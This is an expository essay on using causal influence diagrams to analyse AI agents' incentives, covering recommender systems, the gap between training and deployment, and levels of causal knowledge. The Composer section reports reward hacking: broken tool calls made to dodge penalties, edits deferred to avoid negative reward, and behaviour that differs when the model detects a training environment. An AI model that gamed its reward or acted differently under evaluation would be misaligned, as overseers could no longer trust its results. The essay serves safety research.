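# Validating causal influence diagrams of AI agents against the systems they describe

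## What is a causal influence diagram, and what does it say about an AI agent?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the choices an agent makes, the quantity it tries to maximise, and the features of the world relevant to either. Its arrows represent causal influence, except that arrows into a choice represent information the agent has when it chooses. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system would gain from influencing and which it would gain from responding to. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks may gain from changing its users' opinions, and an analyst can see this in the graph without reading the system's code or watching it run.

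We infer the agent's incentives from the graph, so if the graph is wrong, our conclusions about those incentives may be wrong too.

### Causes and interventions

The diagram is based on a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent everything the model leaves out. They are random and independent of one another, and once their values are fixed, the functions determine the values of all the variables. The graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. It must be acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. When two things influence each other over time, the modeller uses separate variables for each at different times, such as a person's opinion before and after reading something.

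An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone. This differs from observing that X equals x. Wet grass is evidence of rain, but wetting it with a hose does not make it rain. An intervention on X can change another variable only if a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, leads from X to that variable. Omitting a path is therefore a much stronger claim than including one. A missing path implies that no setting of X would ever affect the variable, while a path leaves open how large the influence is and even whether there is any.

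### The recommender

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends posts to a user. The choice of posts is the *decision node*, D, which in the simplest version has two values, political and apolitical. The user's opinion, O, is a *chance node*, an ordinary variable of the environment. Clicks, U, are the *utility node*, because the designers have set the system to maximise them. Three arrows connect the nodes: D → O, because posts can change the user's opinion; O → U, because the user's opinion affects what they click on; and D → U, because some posts attract more clicks whatever the user's opinion.

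In the underlying model, the opinion and the clicks each have a function that determines their value, but the decision has none until someone supplies a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose based on what it observes. With a policy, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work in it as in any other. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives higher expected utility.

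A fuller version of the same diagram has two more nodes. One is the user's original opinion, before any posts appear, and the other is the system's estimate of that opinion. Arrows run from the original opinion to the estimate and to the later, influenced opinion. The arrow from the estimate to the posts is an *information arrow*, which shows the information available to the system when it chooses the posts. No arrow runs directly from the original opinion to the posts, because the system has no direct access to what the user thinks.

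### The incentive to control

Users' opinions might change as a by-product of a recommender doing its job well, so a change in opinions does not establish that the recommender has an incentive to cause it. To test for that incentive, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual to isolate how the recommender's choices affect its objective through users' opinions.

As an invented example, suppose political posts stir up half of all users and apolitical posts stir up nobody. Every user clicks twice, plus once more if shown political posts and three more times if stirred up. Political posts then bring in 4.5 clicks per user on average and apolitical posts 2, so the optimal policy is to show political posts. A user who is stirred up by them clicks six times. In an ordinary counterfactual, where the same user sees apolitical posts instead, they click twice. In the nested counterfactual,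 the user still sees political posts but holds the opinion they would have had after seeing apolitical ones, and clicks three times. Showing this user political posts therefore gained the system four clicks, three of them because the posts changed the user's opinion.

Averaged over all users, the nested counterfactual gives 3 clicks, where the optimal policy actually gets 4.5. Because these differ, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on opinion. The general condition is that, under every optimal policy π*,

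$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D]$$

where pa_D is what the agent observes before deciding, d is an alternative decision, and U with the subscript X_d is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under d, while the decision itself and its effects by other routes stayed as they were. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, who gave the first version of the definition, spell out the quantifiers: for every optimal policy there must be at least one observation of positive probability, and at least one alternative decision, for which the two sides differ. A more intuitive reading comes from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts through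 every other route. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender, influenced opinion and clicks both lie on such a path. The original opinion does not, because what the system shows cannot change the opinion the user held beforehand.

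The test also suggests a repair. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, in place of the clicks that actually occur. The influenced opinion then has no arrow to the utility, and the path through it is gone. They attach a condition: the prediction must concern the original user, without baking in changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. (Critics later found a flaw in the redesign even so.)

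The definition excludes side effects by design. If the invented numbers were changed so that being stirred up added no clicks, political posts would still be optimal, with three clicks against two, and would still stir up half the users. But the system would have no incentive to control opinion, because changing it would gain no clicks. A finding of no control incentive on a variable therefore does not guarantee that the system will leave the variable alone.

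### The incentive to respond

The second concept concerns what the agent reacts to. A variable X has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, there is some value x and some setting ε of the noise terms for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

In words, the agent would have decided differently in at least one case if X had been set to x. The comparison holds the policy fixed, so it tests whether the rule the agent has already adopted would give a different output, not whether the agent would adopt a new rule.

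To test for this in the graph, one first deletes the useless information arrows and then looks for a directed path from X to the decision. An observation is useless if, for an agent that knows its other observations and its own decision, it carries no further information about any utility the decision can affect. A rule called d-separation determines this from the graph alone. One traces every route between the observation and each such utility, ignoring which way the arrows point. A known variable in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the route. Two arrows that meet (A → B ← C) also block it, unless the agent knows B or something downstream of B. If every route is blocked, one deletes the information arrow.

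*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system observes a step count from a fitness tracker and a noisy estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count. The estimate adds no information beyond the step count, so its arrow to the decision is removed, while the step count's arrow is kept. The user's physical activity determines the right intake. The system cannot measure activity, but activity influences the decision through the step count, so it meets the criterion for a response incentive.

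In the recommender, the user's original opinion passes for the same reason. It shapes the system's estimate, and the estimate is useful because the original opinion also shapes their later opinion, which affects clicks. This incentive is welcome because the designers want posts that suit the user's interests. An incentive to respond to a shutdown button would also be welcome. In a diagram with a single decision, no chance node can pass both this test and the test for control, because it would have to be both upstream and downstream of the decision, and the graph has no cycles.

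### What a path establishes, and what a missing path establishes

Both tests use only the graph, but the two definitions also depend on functions and probabilities that the graph does not contain. The theorems therefore establish whether a diagram *admits* an incentive, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it. Finding a path shows that some system with this graph has the incentive, and finding none shows that no such system does.

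The proofs for the control incentive show the difference. Suppose there is no directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Then either the decision cannot change X, or X cannot change the utility. In both cases, giving X the value it would have had under another decision leaves the utility unchanged, whatever the noise and the functions are. For the opposite direction, Everitt and colleagues assume that such a path exists and construct a system in which every variable along it copies the one before, and all other variables are 0. The decision is 0 or 1, and the utility equals the decision. The best decision is then 1, and if X had taken the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would have dropped to 0.

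The system under study may differ from this constructed one, so a path is a reason to examine the system more closely. A recommender whose agitated users click no more than calm ones has the same graph as one whose agitated users click three times more, but only the second has the incentive. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is or how the agent would act on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, points out that when an agent's conduct affects its overseer's decision through what the overseer observes, the path test admits a control incentive on that observation whether the agent informs the overseer honestly or manipulates them.

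A finding that a diagram admits no incentive is far stronger than a finding that it admits one, because it covers every model that shares the graph, but it depends on the arrows that the author left out. In another example from *Agent Incentives*, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grade, while gender has no effect on performance. The diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender. If an arrow were added from gender to performance, the diagram would admit one on gender too.

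In the control test, an extra arrow in the diagram can only add warnings, and a missing arrow can only remove them. In the response test, an extra arrow can also remove warnings, because a wrongly drawn information arrow can make another observation look redundant. For example, the estimate of walking distance was redundant only because the system actually had the step count.

### From decision analysis to AI incentives

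Influence diagrams began as a tool for human decision-making, not as causal claims about machines. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. There were too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the method in a founding paper, *Influence Diagrams*, and it spread through decision analysis, which helps people choose well under uncertainty.

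In these older diagrams, an arrow into a chance node stood for probabilistic dependence. In the mid-1990s, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* used a bet on a fair coin to show why that falls short of causation. Whether the bettor wins depends on the bet, but the chance of winning is one half either way, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. An ordinary influence diagram can therefore lack an arrow where there is a real causal effect. A year earlier, their paper *A Decision-Based View of Causality* had introduced the name "causal influence diagram" for a stricter kind, in which a variable can change with the decisions only if at least one of its parents in the graph changes too. Everitt and colleagues use the name in an even stronger sense, with causal arrows throughout the graph, and show that the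 weaker sense can get incentives wrong.

In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid contributed what he called functional influence diagrams, in which chance and utility nodes have functions and decision nodes have none until an agent picks one. The fitness-tracker paper first applied the diagrams to AI incentives in 2019. It defined its main concepts by what an agent would gain from observing or manipulating something if it could, which turned out to be too broad. Carey and colleagues remark that a chess program would always count as having an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no way of doing so. Their control and response incentives take into account what the agent can actually do. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that they later added the word "instrumental" to distinguish control as a means to an end from control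 as a side effect.

Researchers currently use causal influence diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

In decision analysis, Heckerman and Shachter used a causal diagram to record the beliefs of the person making the decision. Two people could hold different diagrams of smoking and lung cancer and both be "correct", provided each acted consistently with their own. Everitt and colleagues instead use the diagram to predict the behaviour of an AI system that someone else has trained. The analyst's beliefs are then no longer enough, because the prediction can fail if the arrows do not match the world in which the system operates.

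### The assumption behind the verdicts

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges in its closing discussion that, for its results, "the causal relationships between variables must be known". It notes that all causal modelling shares this problem, but that in the design of incentives, causal relationships often follow directly from the design choices for an agent and its objective. It adds that causal diagrams cannot easily express relationships that change over time.

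Other accounts also start from the graph. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the method as deriving an agent's incentives "given a causal graph". *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for such a graph: a standard template, prior knowledge, or an algorithm that learns the structure. Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model.

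The graph therefore needs checking, but Dawid (2024) warns in *What Is a Causal Graph?* that a graph is a geometric object with no causal meaning of its own. Asking whether it is correct first requires an account of causation that does not refer to the graph. Dawid favours an account based on intervention, in which A has a causal effect on B if the distribution of B varies with the value that something outside the system sets A to. Under this account, an experiment could provide evidence for or against an arrow, although claims about different kinds of incentive require different amounts of causal knowledge. Besides the arrows, a causal influence diagram specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives and the information available to it, and any of these can also be wrong.

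The reply about design choices largely holds for part of the recommender's diagram. The engineers know which inputs the system receives and what they reward it for, because they chose both. But whether posts shift opinions, and whether shifted opinions alter clicks, are facts about the users, and the control incentive on opinion depends on the two arrows that represent these effects.

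## Does the diagram describe the training process, the deployed system or the agent's beliefs?

A recommender system can have different causal structures in training and in deployment. Suppose engineers train it to predict which posts people clicked on in stored records. Its predictions cannot change the opinions those people held when they clicked, so a diagram of the training process has no arrow from posts to opinions, but a diagram of the deployed system needs one. A third diagram could show the system's beliefs, meaning the causal model it acts on, which may or may not include the effect on opinions. Evidence that would correct one of these diagrams may have no bearing on the others, so an analyst has to say which of the three a diagram is meant to describe.

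### Three things one drawing can stand for

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, distinguishes M*, the diagram of the environment's true structure, from M^A, the diagram of the agent's beliefs about that environment. The paper assumes that both diagrams have the same variables and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, so the arrows into the decision are the same in both and only the other arrows can differ.

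In one of their examples, a football referee has to decide from the linesmen's calls whether a player is offside. The calls are always correct, so M* has an arrow from the player's position to the calls. The referee wrongly believes that someone has bribed the linesmen, so M^A has no such arrow. The referee therefore ignores a correct call and disallows a good goal, whereas someone who had only M* would expect the referee to follow the calls.

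Training and deployment are both conditions of M*. Friedl and colleagues treat the move from one to the other as an intervention that gives some variables new probabilities and may also give them new causes. The training diagram and the deployment diagram can therefore have different arrows and both be true.

Researchers have mostly used the diagrams to describe the training process. In the fitness-tracker paper, Everitt and colleagues note that different algorithms and training paradigms can lead to different diagrams. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, ask how we know that a diagram accurately models a training setup. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) states more exactly that its diagrams describe the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the structure that generates the data.

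Conclusions about an agent's incentives can reverse depending on which of these the diagram describes. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) discuss a system that predicts stock prices. If its training labels do not depend on its answers, the training diagram has no arrow from answer to price, and they expect the deployed system to keep acting as if its answers do not affect the price, whether or not they do. If engineers instead take each label from the market after traders have acted on the prediction, the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, it can predict that a stock will be worthless in a week, and if enough traders trust it, the company goes bankrupt and the prediction earns full reward. This difference in incentive comes from training, and traders may treat the two systems in exactly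 the same way once they are in use.

Reading the diagram as a description of training can also leave out effects that matter. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers an objective that rewards only randomness in the policy. Training then selects the random policy regardless of its effect on people, but random behaviour might still change how their preferences develop. The paper therefore judges incentives by the environment's actual dynamics, and describes its notion as broader and more conservative. However, this notion no longer separates influence as a means from influence as a side effect, the distinction that the instrumental control incentive was meant to draw.

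### The thermostat and the frozen policy

If the diagram describes the training process, it is less clear what the decision node stands for. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In one of the paper's examples, someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat is not an agent because it does not adapt. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so the combination is an agent.

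"Discovering Agents" extends the argument to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. After training, the policy is usually frozen, so it would change only if someone retrained it in a different environment. The paper therefore counts the training process plus the policy as an agent, but generally not the policy alone.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, ends up where it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so a trained mouse goes right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips with probability 0.75, going left becomes the better choice, again by 70% to 30%. A mouse that trains on the new ice learns to go left, while a mouse with a frozen policy keeps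 going right and finds the cheese 30% of the time.

A system with a frozen policy can still respond to what it observes, but it cannot change its policy when the consequences of following it change. The thermostat reacts to temperature, and the response incentive, which holds the policy fixed, applies to it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish *pre-policy* interventions, which happen before the agent settles on a policy and to which it can adapt, from *post-policy* interventions, which happen too late for the agent to adapt. Changing the ice in every episode from which the mouse learns is pre-policy, while changing it in a single episode after learning has finished is post-policy.

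Everitt, Kumar and colleagues seem more willing to apply incentive analysis to frozen systems. They concede that a deployed policy receives no reward and that its utility is "a kind of fiction". But they argue that it still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, so the incentives from training still predict its behaviour. I think the two positions are compatible if the prediction is limited to conditions like those in training.

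A mouse with a frozen policy goes right as if it wanted the cheese, and that description predicts its behaviour as long as the ice stays the same. If the ice changes so that a mouse wanting the cheese would go left, the frozen policy still takes it right, and the description's prediction is wrong.

### Models that adapt within a conversation

Kenton and colleagues say that a learnt policy is not an agent "in general", which leaves room for exceptions. Language models are an obvious candidate because, although their weights may be frozen, they can change what they do when a user tells them something new. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring its speed by changing mechanisms at different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow thicker fur over evolutionary time,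 and a language model can learn some things from its prompt.

Friedl and colleagues build this kind of adaptation into their definition of an agent as a map from distribution shifts to policies. Given a change in the environment, the map returns a rule for acting in the changed environment. Their example is an AI weather reporter that learns, during deployment, that its station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its utility depends on the real weather, a capable reporter stops repeating the gauge's reading and instead estimates the wind from the other measurements or from how windy the place usually is.

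One could also run the thermostat test on a language model. Suppose a coding model's delete command starts moving files to an archive, and someone tells the model. If it stops using the command to free up disk space, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. If nobody tells it and no output reveals the change, it can't adapt, and a person couldn't either. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people would usually adapt if suitably informed. An ordinary thermostat has no input through which anyone could inform it.

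Whether the model's policy has changed in this case depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. The weights define a single rule that takes in the whole conversation and produces the next output. If the diagram represents that rule as the policy, the message about the delete command is one more observation, and the policy stays the same. Alternatively, the modeller can treat the early part of the conversation as producing a policy for the rest of it, and then the message has changed the policy. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. Under the second approach, a language model can be an agent within a conversation, but only for changes it can learn about there. For all other changes, the system that adapts is still the model plus its training.

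### From a verdict about training to a prediction about use

Suppose a training diagram shows an incentive to control some variable. To predict that the deployed system will act on that incentive, one needs four premises:

1. The training diagram is right, and the incentive is actually present in training and not merely possible given the graph.
2. Training found a policy that is close to optimal.
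3. The policy pursues the same outcome in deployment.
4. The deployed system has the same arrows as the training set-up.

Engineers can check the training diagram by reading the code that computes the reward and by intervening on the training environment, which they control. They can also check it against the trained policy. If the policy earns reward by a route that the diagram lacks, the diagram is wrong.

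Near-optimality matters because the definitions of incentives refer to optimal policies. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour that assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals. Evaluators can test this by comparing the policy's score with the best score anyone can find, and by checking whether more training still improves it. How close to optimal the policy must be depends on how much the behaviour in question affects the score. In the invented recommender, political posts brought in 4.5 clicks and apolitical posts 2, so any policy within 10% of the optimum has to show political posts at least 82% of the time. If apolitical posts brought in 4.4 clicks, a policy that never showed a political post would also be within 10%.

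High scores in training cannot show that the policy will pursue the same outcome elsewhere, because two objectives can favour the same policies in every training condition. Evidence of which outcome it pursues has to come from situations where the objectives favour different actions.

One can check that the arrows are the same by comparing the two set-ups component by component, or by adding a suspected arrow and measuring its effect. *CAVEAT* (2026) does the second with agents that operate computers on a user's behalf. It tests them in nine simulated marketplaces that may serve an objective other than the user's, for example by changing which options the agent sees or how much effort it takes to inspect them. It measures Δ = R(E₀) − R(E), the agent's result in a neutral version of the marketplace minus its result in the version with competing incentives. The two versions differ only in how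 the marketplace presents the choice, so a large Δ means that the agent can solve the task but the marketplace steers it away from the user's best option.

The consequences of a mismatch between training and deployment depend on which of the two has the extra arrow. If deployment lacks an arrow that the policy relied on, the policy may keep trying to use that path even though it no longer works. If deployment has an arrow that training lacked, training never rewarded a frozen policy for exploiting it, although the policy may still cause side effects through it. A system that adapts in context or is retrained could learn to exploit the new arrow.

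### Composer in training and in use

The company Cursor developed Composer, a language model for programming. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor's coding tool became Grok Build on November 30. The tool kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to files, commands and the user.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main training process. The model receives a task and a codebase, works on them in a virtual machine, and earns reward for code that is correct, succinct and well engineered. The reward also covers communication style and penalises long or laborious solutions. Cursor tries to keep the diagram's arrows the same as in deployment by training in the same harness and running a shadow copy of its production backend. But it deliberately removes some tools during training,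 checks the inputs to others more strictly, and restricts internet access through a proxy to limit outside effects. In deployment, users can add tools. The tutorial site Real Python lists plugins and MCP servers, which connect the agent to outside services, among the ways to customise the product. The agent's actions can then reach systems that its training environment did not contain.

How closely the training environment resembles production matters because the model may detect the difference. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes work out whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. A diagram can represent this with an information arrow from the signs of a simulation to the model's decision. A policy that uses this information can score well in training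 and act differently in production, even if every other arrow is the same.

Memory also adds arrows. During training, Composer summarises its own work so that it can continue beyond its context limit, and the final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions. The training diagram therefore needs arrows from each summary to later decisions. Real Python describes rules files that carry guidelines across a whole codebase in deployment. If an agent edits one of these files, its decision can change what it observes in a later session. The rewards described in Cursor's report are for single attempts at a task, so they would not reflect this effect.

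The diagram may also need to account for other agents. According to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), agents in one session of the terminal version can message each other, share findings and receive corrections as they work. Engadget adds that this version supports models from Anthropic and Google, so some of those messages could come from models that Cursor did not train. The diagram's utilities may need to change as well as its arrows. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, warn that several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of any member. If they did, a diagram with a separate utility for each model would leave out the goal that best explains their joint behaviour.

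Retraining on users changes the diagram most. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hardest part of the production environment to simulate. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real interactions. It collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. This creates a path from Composer's output through the user's reaction to the reward, so the diagram now admits a control incentive on the user's reaction. In a test on Composer 1.5, the method raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Better code would produce these results, but a model that had become better at keeping users content might produce them too, and the diagram is the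 same in both cases.

Each release of Composer has frozen weights, but later releases would adapt if users began to react differently. By the thermostat argument, the agent is Composer together with the pipeline that retrains it. Cursor states that it never trains on the code of users who turn on Privacy Mode, which is the default for Enterprise teams, so the retraining arrow does not run from every user.

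Retraining also exposed arrows that nobody had intended. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward. A diagram based on the intended reward would have missed both arrows, even though Cursor's engineers had designed the reward. Training on synthetic tasks has the same problem. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained the next version on 25 times as many of these tasks and warned that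 this had made the model more prone to exploiting flaws in its rewards.

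## What must the arrows mean for a claim about incentives to follow?

An arrow from posts to opinions can mean several things, even after an analyst has settled which system the diagram describes. It can mean that knowing which post a user saw helps predict their opinion, that showing everyone a different post would change how many people hold each opinion, or that a particular user would have held a different opinion after seeing a different post. These readings require different amounts of causal knowledge, and so do the claims about incentives that analysts draw from the arrows.

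### Three levels of causal knowledge

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting causal questions into three levels. *Association* questions are about what we can infer about one variable from observing another. *Intervention* questions are about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside the system. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in an actual case if something about it had been different.

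One of their examples has a different answer at each level. In this population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop a certain symptom, and physicians tend to give the drug to patients who have that symptom. The drug saves resistant patients and kills everyone else. In the hospital's records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if the physicians gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The counterfactual question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, and the answer is about 2%. The first comparison comes from the records and a randomised trial would provide the second, but the 2% comes from the model's functions, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died.

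Bareinboim and colleagues prove that knowledge at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the next. Two levels *collapse* for a model if every other model that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher one. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, among structural causal models over a given finite set of variables, those with any such collapse have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. To separate interventions from counterfactuals, the proof takes two settings of the noise that make a variable respond differently to some intervention, and swaps those responses in a small share of cases. This changes how responses combine within a single case but leaves the results of every experiment the same. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*,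 use a different notion of size to prove a similar result, that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models.

The exceptions matter for AI systems because engineers build some of them on purpose. If Y always copies X, then setting X and watching Y reveals everything about how Y depends on X, because no noise makes one case differ from another. Code that converts a logged click into a reward works like this. The theorem also allows data from one level to answer some questions at a higher level when combined with an assumed causal graph.

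### Which claims need which level

Besides control and response incentives, Everitt and colleagues analyse two older concepts from decision analysis. A variable has *value of information* if the agent could attain higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. It has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing the variable's function as well as its own policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

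where g is the function that the agent puts in place of the variable's own.

| Claim about a variable X | What the definition compares | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The best attainable utility with and without observing X | Association |
| Value of control | The best attainable utility with and without a free choice of X's function | Intervention |
| Response incentive | The decision in one case, and the decision in the same case if X were different | Counterfactual |
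| Instrumental control incentive | The utility in one case, and the utility in the same case if X had followed another decision | Counterfactual |

Everitt and colleagues note that value of information does not require a causal diagram, only the joint probabilities of the variables under each policy. Carey (2024) points out in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that these probabilities do contain a little causal knowledge, because they describe the effects of choosing a policy. But value of control depends on what would happen if something other than the policy set one of the remaining variables, which the probabilities don't show.

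### Why a partly causal diagram gives wrong answers

Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition constrains only how variables change with the decision. If the decision cannot affect two variables, the arrow between them may point either way, as long as the diagram gives the correct probabilities.

The fitness tracker shows why this is too weak. Suppose an analyst reverses the arrow from physical activity to step count and recalculates the probabilities to fit. The new diagram gives the same joint probabilities under every policy, and it meets Heckerman and Shachter's condition. It also gives activity the same value of information, since knowing the user's true activity would help the system just as much. But the new diagram has no directed path from activity to the decision, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to respond to activity. The system does respond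 to it, through the step count. Everitt and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that claims about response incentives require the arrows upstream of the decision to be causal too.

Errors downstream of the decision can be just as hard to detect. Suppose that a political post always stirs users up, that an apolitical post never does, and that users click exactly when they are stirred up. The accurate diagram is D → O → U. A rival diagram has the arrows D → O and D → U, so the post causes the click directly and the user's opinion has no effect on it. Whatever policy the recommender follows, both diagrams predict the same posts, opinions and clicks, and both satisfy the weaker condition. But the system has a control incentive on opinion only in the accurate diagram. To tell the diagrams apart, someone would have to change a user's opinion without changing the post, for example by calming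 them down after they had seen a political post, and check whether they still clicked.

Heckerman and Shachter also used a stricter form of diagram that supports counterfactuals only for variables downstream of the decision, so Everitt and colleagues could not use it to define response incentives.

### An incentive the optimal policy does not act on

The earlier invented recommender stirred up its users and gained clicks by doing so. With other numbers, a system can have a control incentive on opinion and still choose the post that shifts opinion less. Suppose opinion is either 0 or 1, and the system can show a neutral or a polarising post:

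| | Neutral post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opinion 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a click at opinion 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of a click at opinion 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A neutral post brings in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34 clicks on average. A polarising post brings in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. The optimal policy is therefore to show neutral posts.

In the nested counterfactual, users still see the neutral post, but they hold the opinions that a polarising post would have given them. The average is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. Since 0.42 differs from 0.34, the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Switching to polarising posts would gain 0.08 clicks by changing opinions but would lose 0.14 because users with any given opinion like those posts less.

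Statisticians call the 0.08 a *natural indirect effect*, and Carey and colleagues note that their control incentive is equivalent to such an effect being nonzero under every optimal policy. The finding does not predict that the system will polarise anyone, but it does show what could make polarising people optimal. If the system could also show a third post that shifted opinions as much as the polarising one but was as good at attracting clicks as the neutral one, that post would bring in 0.42 clicks, and the optimal policy would switch to it.

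Value of control is easier to establish in this example. If the system could set everyone's opinion to 1, neutral posts would bring in 0.5 clicks. Researchers could measure that figure by changing opinions directly in an experiment.

### Computing the nested counterfactual from experiments

No user sees a neutral post while holding the opinion that a polarising post would have given them, so an ordinary trial cannot observe the 0.42. The calculation combined two groups of users instead, taking opinions from those who saw polarising posts and click rates from those who saw neutral ones. This is the *mediation formula*:

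$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_p}] = \sum_{o} \mathbb{E}[U \mid D = n,\, O = o]\; P(O = o \mid D = p)$$

where n is the neutral post, p is the polarising post, and the policy is to show n. A trial that shows posts at random supplies both factors on the right. If some background trait affects both opinions and clicks, and posts cannot change that trait, the analyst can measure it, apply the formula separately at each of its values and average the results.

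Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, state the assumption the formula needs. The opinion a user would hold after a polarising post must be statistically independent of whether they would click on a neutral post at a given opinion. They call this a *cross-world* assumption because it relates what a user would do in one situation to what the same user would do in an incompatible one. Structural causal models with independent noise satisfy it automatically, and Everitt and colleagues define incentives in such models. The control incentive on opinion is therefore identifiable given their diagram of the simple recommender.

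Suppose, though, that an unrecorded trait determines how a user's opinion responds to polarising posts and how readily they click on neutral ones, but affects neither their response to neutral posts nor their clicks on polarising ones. In a trial, opinions and clicks would look unconfounded in both groups, but the formula could be badly wrong. After a polarising post, 60% of users hold opinion 1. With a neutral post, 50% of users would click if they held opinion 1 and 30% would click if they held opinion 0. The nested counterfactual is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the users who would click under each opinion overlap as much as possible with those who hold that opinion after a polarising post, and 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 if they overlap as little as possible. Any value in between is possible, including 0.34, at which there is no control incentive. Every randomised experiment on posts and opinions would give the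 same results throughout that range.

Wang and colleagues show how restrictive the assumption of independent noise is, using an example with a background variable, a treatment and an outcome, each with two values. A full description of how all three would respond in every situation has 127 free parameters. The usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding reduces this to 123, while independent noise reduces it to 19. Most of the 104 additional constraints are cross-world assumptions that can't be tested even by randomising the treatment.

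### A dependence that no experiment on averages can find

Suppose W is 0 or 1 and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, V equals W, and if it lands tails, V equals 1 − W. Whichever way the coin lands, changing W would change V. But V is 1 half the time whether someone sets W to 0 or to 1, so a randomised experiment would show no effect. Its results would be the same if V were the outcome of the coin toss alone.

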